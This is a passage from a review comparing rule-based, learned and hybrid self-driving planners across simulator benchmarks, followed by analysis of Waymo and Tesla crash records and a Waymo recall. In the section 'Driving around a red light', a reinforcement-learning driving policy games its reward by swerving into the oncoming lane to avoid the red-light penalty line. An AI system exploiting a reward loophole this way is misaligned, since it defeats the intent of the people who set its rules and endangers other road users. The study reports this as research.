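Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its learned planner with each of the sixteen textbook planners in turn. These planners received the objects UniAD detected, its forecasts of their movements and its estimate of where the road was, but no map. Each returned six points, half a second apart, for the same controller to follow. The test ran in HUGSIM, which reconstructs real scenes and adds cars as hazards. HUGSIM's score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average score for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision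 and comfort. Look tuned the planners on other data and used the same settings in HUGSIM.

Across 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. The sixteen textbook planners scored from 26.2 to 41.8, nine of them higher than UniAD's and seven lower. Six of the higher scores and two of the lower ones differed from UniAD's by more than twice the standard error of the difference. The best planner, at 41.8, searched for a drivable path with Hybrid A* and then optimised the motion along it. Another planner combined the same optimisation with RRT*, which searches by random sampling, and scored 41.0, so the best result was probably not due to chance.

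The size of the gain depended on the hazard:

| Added car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
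| Steering at the self-driving car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the textbook planner, which searches for a way round. To avoid moving cars, the textbook planner compares its planned position with the position UniAD forecasts for the other car at each time step. Those forecasts didn't anticipate cars swerving towards it, so it did no better than UniAD's planner in those scenarios. In the worst of them, the faster UniAD planner had already passed when the other car arrived, but the slower textbook planner was hit.

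However, slowness doesn't explain the overall result. Look compared the two planners' speeds over the first four seconds. The textbook planner gained 14.6 points in the 110 scenarios where the speeds nearly matched, but only 4.0 in the 133 where it was much slower.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception software, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. That attribution isn't certain, because the two cars received different images once their paths diverged, and the textbook planner may sometimes have succeeded because it had a better view. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and the fault could lie with perception, planning or both. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner avoided hitting a car but didn't finish the route.

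UniAD is also an old model to compare against. WA-JEPA, a learned model from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, but the textbook planner beat it 34.8 to 30.6 on the second-hardest of the four difficulty levels. On other versions of HUGSIM, the larger of Xiaomi's two DriveZero models scored 48.7, and *TerraTransfer++* (2026), a camera-based planner taught by a self-play policy, scored 54.7. These comparisons are rough, because UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across versions of HUGSIM. Better perception alone wouldn't solve HUGSIM, since the self-play policy that taught TerraTransfer++ scored only 56.2 even though it receives exact object positions and a map.

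Look's result therefore shows that written rules can work with imperfect perception, and that one well-known learned planner drove worse than its perception allowed. It doesn't show that textbook planners beat current learned ones, and nobody has yet repeated the swap with a stronger model. HUGSIM also adds no pedestrians or cyclists and doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which favours a planner that swerves around obstacles. nuPlan does penalise it, and the same textbook planner scored only 81.6 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic.

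### Separating the check from the choice

Mosaic, the highest-scoring hybrid in the Val14 table, combines PDM-Closed with a version of FlowDrive that already uses some hand-written selection. Each planner proposes a trajectory. A shared check rejects any proposal that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming other road users keep their current speed and direction. If both proposals pass, a scoring formula picks one. If both fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², about twice as hard as in the planners' original emergency braking.

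Because the check and the choice are separate, Le Large and colleagues could remove either one and measure the effect. In the first two rows, "own check" means the planners' original check, which works only below 5 m/s.

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | Reactive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, own check | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive hybrid, own check | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
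| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed, shared check | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive hybrid, shared check | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Both planners, shared check (Mosaic) | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

At-fault collisions fell from 25 for each original planner to 16 for Mosaic. The whole reduction came from the shared check and its stronger brake, since either planner alone had about as few at-fault collisions with them as the two planners together. Choosing between two planners reduced the other kinds of failure, so fewer scenarios scored zero and the overall score rose. The check rejected both proposals in only 0.12% of time steps, because one planner usually had an acceptable plan when the other didn't.

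These numbers are small, but the planners drove the same scenarios, which makes the comparison between 25 and 16 stronger. With separate sets of scenarios, that difference could easily be chance. The rise to 40 without a check is too large to dismiss. The result supports using runtime checks, since adding the same check brought a rule-based planner and a largely learned one to almost the same number of collisions.

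Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled Mosaic's scoring weights for time to collision and progress, and the score on Val14 changed by at most 0.33 points. This result bears on the complaint that nobody can justify the weights, such as the 7 for time to collision. The exact weight can decide a close call between two trajectories, but it hardly affects average performance on this benchmark.

### What the score hides about collisions

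A planner can offset collisions in its nuPlan score by driving further. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 16 in the weighted average, so covering 3.2 percentage points more of the human driver's distance in every scenario adds about one point to the final score. Eleven more collisions in Val14's 1,118 scenarios would lower the score by about one point, so a planner that did both would score about the same as before.

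In some published results, a planner avoids more collisions but gets a lower overall score. In the component scores that Wu and colleagues list for reactive traffic, PlanTF scores 95.2 on avoiding at-fault collisions and Diffusion Planner scores 93.1, but their overall scores are 76.1 and 82.7. PlanTF fails the progress gate more often, and the formula penalizes a car that barely moves as heavily as one that hits a pedestrian. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) modified Diffusion Planner and raised its collision score on Val14 from 93.0 to 94.0, but the overall score fell from 82.7 to 81.4 because the car made less progress.

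On collisions alone, the gaps between planners look quite different:

| Planner | Overall score | Collision score |
|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 99.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 | 98.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 97.9 |
| CaRL | 90.6 | 97.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | 82.7 | 93.1 |

TerraZero leads PDM-Closed by only two points overall but loses less than half as many points to collisions. Diffusion Planner loses about seven times as many to collisions as TerraZero. By this measure, the two self-play policies are the safest learned planners in the table, and both are safer than PDM-Closed. TerraZero is harder to rank against Mosaic, which had 16 collisions. TerraZero's one-point loss equals about 11 collisions if each scored zero, or more if some scored 0.5.

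Even the collision score doesn't measure how badly anyone would be hurt. Hitting a pedestrian at 14 m/s and touching another car at 2 m/s can both reduce a scenario's score to zero. Collisions that are someone else's fault don't count. If a planner brakes for no reason and its car is hit from behind, the score may hardly change, though the passengers could be injured.

Pass-or-fail components can also hide changes in driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares an imitation planner before and after reinforcement learning. The planner's Val14 score rose by 3.4 points in non-reactive traffic and 6.7 in reactive traffic, but its sharpest changes in acceleration became harsher. The comfort component barely reflected this because most of the changes stayed within the allowed limits.

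The original score of NAVSIM, the benchmark that Rowe and colleagues used, has a more dangerous flaw because it gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical in everything the score measured, but one trajectory in each pair drove against the direction of its lane for an average of 8.8 metres. The two groups' scores differed by about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. nuPlan's score avoids this particular flaw with its direction gate.

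Researchers may learn little more from Val14 about the safety of the best planners. Le Large and colleagues inspected Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. In five, the scenario began with the car in a collision or about to have one, and in the other five the recording contained false or unstable objects. In two more, the other driver caused the crash, but nuPlan's rule for assigning fault counted it against the self-driving car. They attributed the last four to noisy perception data and to the assumption that other road users keep the same speed and direction. The 1,118 scenarios total less than five hours of driving, and the leading planners now differ by only a handful of events in that time.

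## How each kind fails in unfamiliar situations

Val14 consists mostly of ordinary driving. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. It attributed 28 to problems with the simulation, such as the car starting off the road, and 13 to basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. None of the scenarios required the car to negotiate a lane change with other drivers. A planner can therefore do very well on Val14 without having to deal with a driver who won't let it in.

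### Editing recorded scenes

Hallgarten and colleagues built a harder test, interPlan, by editing scenes from nuPlan. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight tasks:

- squeezing past a parked car
- overtaking a parked car through the oncoming lane
- passing roadworks
- passing crashed cars
- avoiding pedestrians who step out illegally
- changing lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic (three tasks)

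Some other drivers brake as soon as the car starts to enter their lane, and some only once it has fully merged. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scores 80 on Val14 in reactive traffic but only 15 on interPlan, so interPlan's edits changed what good driving requires.

The last four rows come from Le Large and colleagues, and the others from Hallgarten and colleagues.

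| Planner | Type | Val14 (reactive) | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| FlowDrive hybrid | Hybrid | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |

(Some papers, such as *G2DP* (2026), use a version of interPlan with 335 scenarios, so their scores aren't comparable with these.)

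PDM-Closed lost 50 points and the learned planners lost 48 to 64, but they failed in different ways. In the 30 lane-change scenarios, PDM-Closed and IDM never collided or left the road, but they also never reached the lane they needed. The five learned planners that Hallgarten and colleagues tested reached it in 17 to 40% of cases and avoided collisions in 43 to 93%.

Stopping or staying in lane is usually a milder failure than a crash, but these rule-based planners avoided collisions partly because they never attempted to change lanes. With a lane-change rule added, IDM reached the correct lane in 52% of cases but avoided collisions in only 80%, partly because it wrongly predicted that cars approaching from behind would brake. PDM-Closed's total of 42 also overstates its performance, because more than half of it comes from the lane-change scenarios, where the planner scored 62 for driving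 safely and comfortably in the wrong lane.

Mosaic did better by choosing between PDM-Closed and the FlowDrive hybrid at every step. In the scenarios with crashed cars, each planner scored zero alone, but Mosaic scored 29.8. With ten scenarios of each type, that score probably reflects only about three successful drives. Hallgarten and colleagues had already scored 53 in 2024 by letting a language model pick a manoeuvre once a second for PDM-Closed to carry out. Their planner often switched between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck behind the obstacle.

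### Why PDM-Closed waits behind a parked car

Suppose a parked car's centre is half a metre to the right of the lane's centreline, and both it and the self-driving car are two metres wide. PDM-Closed's leftmost proposals run one metre to the left of the centreline, so the cars' centres would be 1.5 metres apart as they passed. They need to be at least two metres apart for the cars not to touch. The parked car therefore blocks all 15 proposals, and IDM treats it as a car to follow.

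Once the self-driving car has stopped, its speed and closing speed are both zero, and the IDM equation reduces to

a = a_max [1 − (s0/s)²]

With a standstill distance s0 of two metres, a stopped car has zero acceleration when the gap s is two metres. The parked car never moves, and the equation doesn't include how long the car behind it has waited, so that car waits indefinitely.

An engineer can foresee this failure from the code. With cars of this width, PDM-Closed can pass only if the parked car's centre is at least a metre from the centreline. Its interPlan scores are consistent with this limit. It scored 74 for squeezing past parked cars but 9 for overtaking them, where it got past only in the easiest scenario. An engineer can also see a possible repair from the code, which is to include neighbouring lanes, as Ghosh and colleagues did in RAD.

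PDM-Closed's failures with pedestrians are harder to foresee. It scored 48 in those scenarios, while plain IDM, which it is built from, scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute this to PDM-Closed looking only two seconds ahead when it judges possible speeds. In two scenarios, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that two-second window. In another, the car swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

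### Gaps that are too narrow

A self-driving car should stop if there is no room to pass. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested this in the CARLA simulator by placing two parked cars closer and closer together until they blocked the road. In 12 runs, the gap was narrower than the 2.3 metres that the self-driving car needed, including mirrors and a safety margin. The rule-based driver stopped in all 12, as did two of the six learned drivers. Another learned driver stopped in 11, but two others drove into the parked cars every time. One of those two still scored higher than the rule-based driver on CARLA's usual driving score, averaging 52.2 on the blocked gaps compared with 37.8.

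Bulat and colleagues therefore also measured how often each driver made the right decision, meaning it passed cleanly where there was room and stopped where there wasn't. Always stopping would score 0.5. Averaged over several kinds of obstacle and oncoming traffic, the rule-based driver scored 0.74 and the best learned one 0.60. The rule-based driver had an advantage, however, because it gets exact positions from the simulator, while most of the learned ones rely on sensors.

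Good behaviour at one obstacle did not reliably predict good behaviour at another. In every run, the rule-based driver hit a vending machine that stuck out into its lane, although there was always room to pass. Learned drivers that reliably stopped at a blocked gap rarely waited for a break in oncoming traffic before turning left.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) altered scenarios so that another vehicle created the danger, for example by braking hard or cutting in. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in the altered scenarios than in the originals. The failure rate of a planner that wasn't learned rose by a similar amount, from 1% to 8%, though it ran in a different simulation framework.

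### Driving around a red light

A planner trained by reinforcement learning can fail because people specified the reward badly. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, researchers trained two small networks on a map of Tartu, in steps of a tenth of a second, with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road edge | −C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) |
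| Crossing the line at a red light | −C |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | up to −0.01 per step |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step |
| Position and direction in the lane | small rewards or penalties per step |

Each C varied between 0 and 1 from driver to driver, as in GIGAFLOW, and the researchers set it to 1 for testing. At that setting, the penalty for hitting another car at 10 m/s is 2 points.

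In this simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, but not across the oncoming lane. At some red lights, one policy moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. This avoided a penalty worth as much as four waypoints.

The researchers reviewed 110 traffic-light violations and 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

| Violation | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
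| Traffic light | Light turned red after the car had crossed the line | 84% |
| Traffic light | Car used the oncoming lane to avoid the line | 16% |
| Stop sign | No other vehicle to give way to | 62% |
| Stop sign | Car gave way, but stopped before or after the line | 24% |
| Stop sign | Car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

Most of these violations came from differences between the training rules and CARLA's. CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line, and the training reward had no penalty for this. It also had no penalty at stop signs, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from the much more common give-way signs. These differences don't account for about 18 drives around a red light and 16 dangerous failures to stop.

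GIGAFLOW had almost no such violations. On one set of CARLA routes, its red-light violation rate was 0.01, compared with 2.20 for the policy that used the oncoming lane. The Tartu researchers believe GIGAFLOW's traffic lights and penalties were very similar to theirs, but don't explain the difference. Therefore, reading a reward function is not enough to predict which loopholes a policy will exploit.

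A hand-written planner with the rule "never cross a red line" would have the same loophole. PDM-Closed stays within a metre of its centreline, so it couldn't use the loophole, but a planner that searches for paths in the oncoming lane could, unless another rule prevented it. The Tartu researchers suggest closing the loophole with a further penalty for driving through a junction on red, which would require retraining the policy.

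The policies also got stuck, much like PDM-Closed. When a car driven by one of them tried to pass a vehicle while another was approaching, it and the approaching car sometimes both braked and neither gave way. The policies also stopped halfway through some tight turns that they had room to finish, possibly because training had included no similar turns. Early versions struggled with unfamiliar vehicle behaviour too, making hardly any progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied how strongly the training cars responded to steering and acceleration.

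### Right for the wrong reason

A network trained by imitation has no reward to exploit, but it can match human drivers by relying on patterns that don't hold in a new situation. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second, and the recorded driver switches between waiting, accelerating and braking six times in a minute. A network that copies the previous action is right in 594 of 600 decisions, or 99%. Its six mistakes come when something has changed, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

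A network can learn a similar shortcut from the car's own speed. A stationary car in the recordings is usually still stationary a moment later, so the network can learn to stay stopped when the car's speed is zero, even after the light turns green. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) calls this driving "by inertia".

Learned planners can rely on the car's own motion as a shortcut and make little use of camera images. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier tests in which severe damage to the images barely changed planners' output, while changes to the car's reported speed had a strong effect. *CausalVAD* (2026) also reports that planning error rose sharply when researchers removed the speed. Easy test scenes make this reliance harder to detect. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), planners given only the car's own motion stopped being competitive when NAVSIM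 removed near-trivial scenes. Developers can discourage shortcuts in training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) gives the example of ChauffeurNet, whose training randomly withheld the car's past motion. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes shortcut learning as an open problem.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, exposed several shortcuts in a planner that had learned by imitating a rule-based driver in CARLA. They changed one input at a time. The planner receives a list of objects instead of images, so they could move or remove any object and see how the plan changed.

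In four scenes, oncoming traffic prevented the car from passing an obstacle. The researchers rotated the car without changing anything else. At about 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, despite the oncoming traffic. The training data came from a rule-based driver that pulled out only when the road was clear, so the road was always clear in the examples where the car was turned.

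At roadworks, the planner reacted to the cones and ignored the main warning sign. When the researchers removed the cones, it planned to drive straight into the obstacle. It also swerved when they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane. A written rule against driving into occupied space would have prevented both mistakes.

Removing a shortcut can create another problem. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's current speed out of a planner's inputs because including it made the planner drive worse. The planner then appeared to infer the car's speed from the speed limit. When they raised the limit, it planned to stop closer to a pedestrian, as if the car were going faster and needed more room to brake.

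None of this was obvious from the planner's score of 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a popular set of short routes in the CARLA simulator, where the rule-based driver scored 97.0. On longer routes through one town, the planner scored 28.6 when its training data included that town and 13.4 when it didn't. Less varied training data may explain some of that drop.

### Signs the planner doesn't know about

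A planner can also break a rule because it has no information about that rule. *TrafficSignBench* adds 34 kinds of traffic sign to real street maps of Moscow and tests planners in 5,800 scenes. In some, the shortest route leads past a no-entry sign. A drive succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

| Planner | No sign information | With hand-written sign rules | Trained to obey signs |
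|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 7.2% | 76.9% | – |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.9% | 80.0% | – |
| PlanT 2.0 (imitation) | 5.9% | 67.3% | 72.3% |

Without sign information, the rule-based and learned planners all failed in over 90% of scenes. CaRL, a learned planner, reached its destination in 73.7% of scenes, more than any other standard planner, but had the lowest success rate. Hand-written rules, such as braking hard before a stop line, helped the learned planners as much as they helped the rule-based IDM.

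Retraining PlanT 2.0 on successful drives worked about as well. To check whether the retrained planner was using the signs, the researchers hid each sign's meaning but left the sign in place as an unlabelled object. Success fell from 72.8% to 15.4% in the 580 scenes they compared, so the improvement depended on the signs. The planner still complied every time at pedestrian crossings, probably because it could use the road markings and pedestrians instead.

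In the full test, the retrained planner violated the sign in only 3.4% of scenes, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and didn't reach its destination. The test doesn't measure how well planners read signs from camera images, because they receive each sign's meaning as data. The benchmark also mostly tests one rule at a time, so it doesn't show how planners handle conflicting signs.

### Does the same situation produce the same driving?

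Engineers can investigate a failure more easily if they can reproduce it, and a learned planner's failures aren't necessarily harder to reproduce. *SUV* (2026) repeated two NAVSIM tests six times with the same trained network and random seed, and the scores were identical to two decimal places every time. These tests are short, however, which gives small differences little time to grow. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran one simulation 30 times with an optimisation-based motion controller, and the results varied because of the timing of separate programs and a solver that doesn't always return the same answer. In CARLA, Bulat and colleagues couldn't reproduce a run even with a fixed traffic seed.

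Small changes to the input can also affect the decision. PlanT 2.0 changed its plan when Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees. A written rule can be even more sensitive. With the 40-metre rule for left turns, a ten-centimetre difference can decide whether the car goes. But an engineer can find that threshold in the code, whereas the researchers had to find PlanT 2.0's by experiment.

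Even simple autopilots can be inconsistent. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found two autopilots that needed much more distance to brake from 27.5 m/s if they started at that speed than if they had just slowed to it from 30 m/s. No published study appears to compare how often small input changes alter the decisions of rule-based and learned planners in the same scenes.

### Can other road users anticipate the car?

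A pedestrian can't read the planner's code, so a planner that is predictable to its engineers may still surprise people on the street. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) say that for a car to be predictable, road users must be able to anticipate its behaviour before they commit to a response. For example, if a pedestrian has to decide within three seconds and needs one second to respond, the car's intention to yield must be clear within two seconds.

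They propose four measures: how closely the car's motion matches what people expect in that setting, how clear its intention is, whether its signals agree with its movements, and how often it brakes or swerves with no visible reason. Clarity of intention is

clarity = 1 − H / log(number of possible manoeuvres)

where H is the entropy, a measure of the observer's uncertainty. If a pedestrian thinks the car is equally likely to yield or go, clarity is 0. If they are 90% sure it will yield, clarity is about 0.53. Human-like driving isn't a requirement.

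The Tartu study tested a learned policy in 63 scenarios where a car on a main road and a car on a side road would have collided if neither slowed down. Copies of the policy drove both cars and never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though it had priority. Hiding the give-way lines changed which car yielded in only one scenario. A human driver who expected the car on the side road to yield would often have been wrong.

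The policy also often did not stop for pedestrians. It stopped for people waiting at a crossing in 39% of cases. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind them in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%.

Rule-based driving can also be hard to anticipate. *Are you a robot?* (Maresca, Grazioli and colleagues, 2024) compared Baidu's Apollo driving system with licensed human drivers in 260 matched pairs of simulated scenes. A small network forecast each car's movements up to about four seconds ahead from its recent motion. The network's errors were significantly larger for Apollo, which often braked and accelerated abruptly. Hallgarten and colleagues class one of Apollo's planners as rule-based, and if the study used that planner, its rules didn't make the car easy to anticipate. A forecasting network is only a rough substitute for a person watching the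 car, though.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports a merging experiment with human drivers. One participant complained that the automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". All the drivers who noticed a difference in the other car's behaviour changed their own, some by speeding up to get ahead and others by keeping a larger distance. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people anticipate a car better with a rule-based planner or a learned one.

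## What crash records on public roads show

Driverless taxis now meet impatient drivers and careless pedestrians every day, whom simulators imitate only roughly. Most of the usable evidence comes from Waymo, because it publishes how far its driverless cars travel in each city. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, which no national rule in the US makes companies report.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

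By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Its public safety data compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
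| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The top row represents about 3 crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with a Poisson model, the usual one for counts of rare events. Under that model, a count of 3 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. Waymo had about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with 1,024 for human drivers, and the range for that reduction is narrower, from 79% to 85%.

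The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The proportional reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars had.

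All of these comparisons depend on the human benchmark. Waymo builds it from police reports and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, most recently *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

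The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars with fewer safety features. To account for old cars, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for drivers overall, and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

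Driverless cars also often have nobody inside to be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. This probably explains some of the reduction in injuries, but it can't explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, since the cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

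### A count by outside researchers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked Waymo's record for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They used Waymo's mileage but decided for themselves which crashes to count. Driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped bumper, while human drivers often don't report much more serious crashes. They therefore read the description of every reported incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 159 passed or might have passed this test.

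Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

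Some groups had too few crashes for the results to be reassuring. Three crashes involved cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger and newer dataset, which shows an 86% reduction, is better evidence about cyclist crashes.

The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of this difference. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo weights its benchmark towards dense districts, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. The two analyses also cover different years. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, about half the lower benchmark, so it does seem to have fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. However, the figure of "90% fewer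 injury crashes" in the city depends heavily on how Waymo chose the comparison.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The required mileage follows from a short calculation. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. With no deaths in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

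r ≤ 3/n

The US average is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet must drive 3 / (1.2 per 100 million) = 250 million miles without a death. With one death, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the requirement rises to about 395 million miles. With two deaths, it rises to about 525 million.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles, but its published totals don't show whether any of their serious crashes was fatal. Even a fleet with half the average human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 4.5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing it.

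The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. The national average covers rural roads and freeways and counts people killed. Teoh and colleagues collected data for Waymo's cities, where human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. With that rate as the benchmark, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

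### Tesla and other fleets

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes that kill someone or send someone to hospital, whether the car was driverless or a person was supervising its driver assistance. Companies with driverless cars must also report less serious crashes. Until June 2025 these included almost any contact, but NHTSA then added a minimum level of property damage, so counts from before and after the change aren't comparable.

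Tesla's driverless record is short. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's own figures in July. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data since July 2025. Nineteen happened with a safety monitor in the front seat. The other 24 happened without one, over nearly 2 million driverless miles through September 2026. The driverless crashes began in May, at three a month, so Tesla must not have counted some of the crashes it had to report as "notable".

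Motorhead's headline overstates what these numbers show. The article mentions one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. If that was the only one with an injury, the data are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from 0.01 to 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, which includes both Waymo's average of 0.67 and the human benchmark for Phoenix of 1.95. The 24 crashes are also not comparable with the 64 that Teoh and colleagues counted for Waymo, because nobody has sorted them by whether a human driver would have called the police.

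Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator, rather than the planner, was driving the Tesla, although Tesla reported its automated system as engaged. Three of them happened after the cars went driverless. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first two months of Tesla's purpose-built taxi, but a count of eight crashes means little without mileage.

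Crash reports on Tesla's supervised system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), reflect the combined performance of driver and planner, because the driver may prevent the planner's mistakes or fail to notice them. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese repost of an October 2025 news agency report, describes an NHTSA investigation into 2.88 million Teslas. The investigation began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, add three fatal crashes and note that redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records.

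Other fleets have published too little mileage data for a comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes involving driverless Cruise cars that might have merited a police report. Without Cruise's mileage, they could calculate the mix of crash types but not the crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

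### Faults in the car's decisions

Recall notices sometimes show whether a car failed to detect something or detected it and chose badly, which crash counts seldom do. Companies write these notices and file them with NHTSA, so the diagnoses below are Waymo's own.

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with its lights flashing, then drove on while children might still have been crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a long-standing feature stops the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it on.

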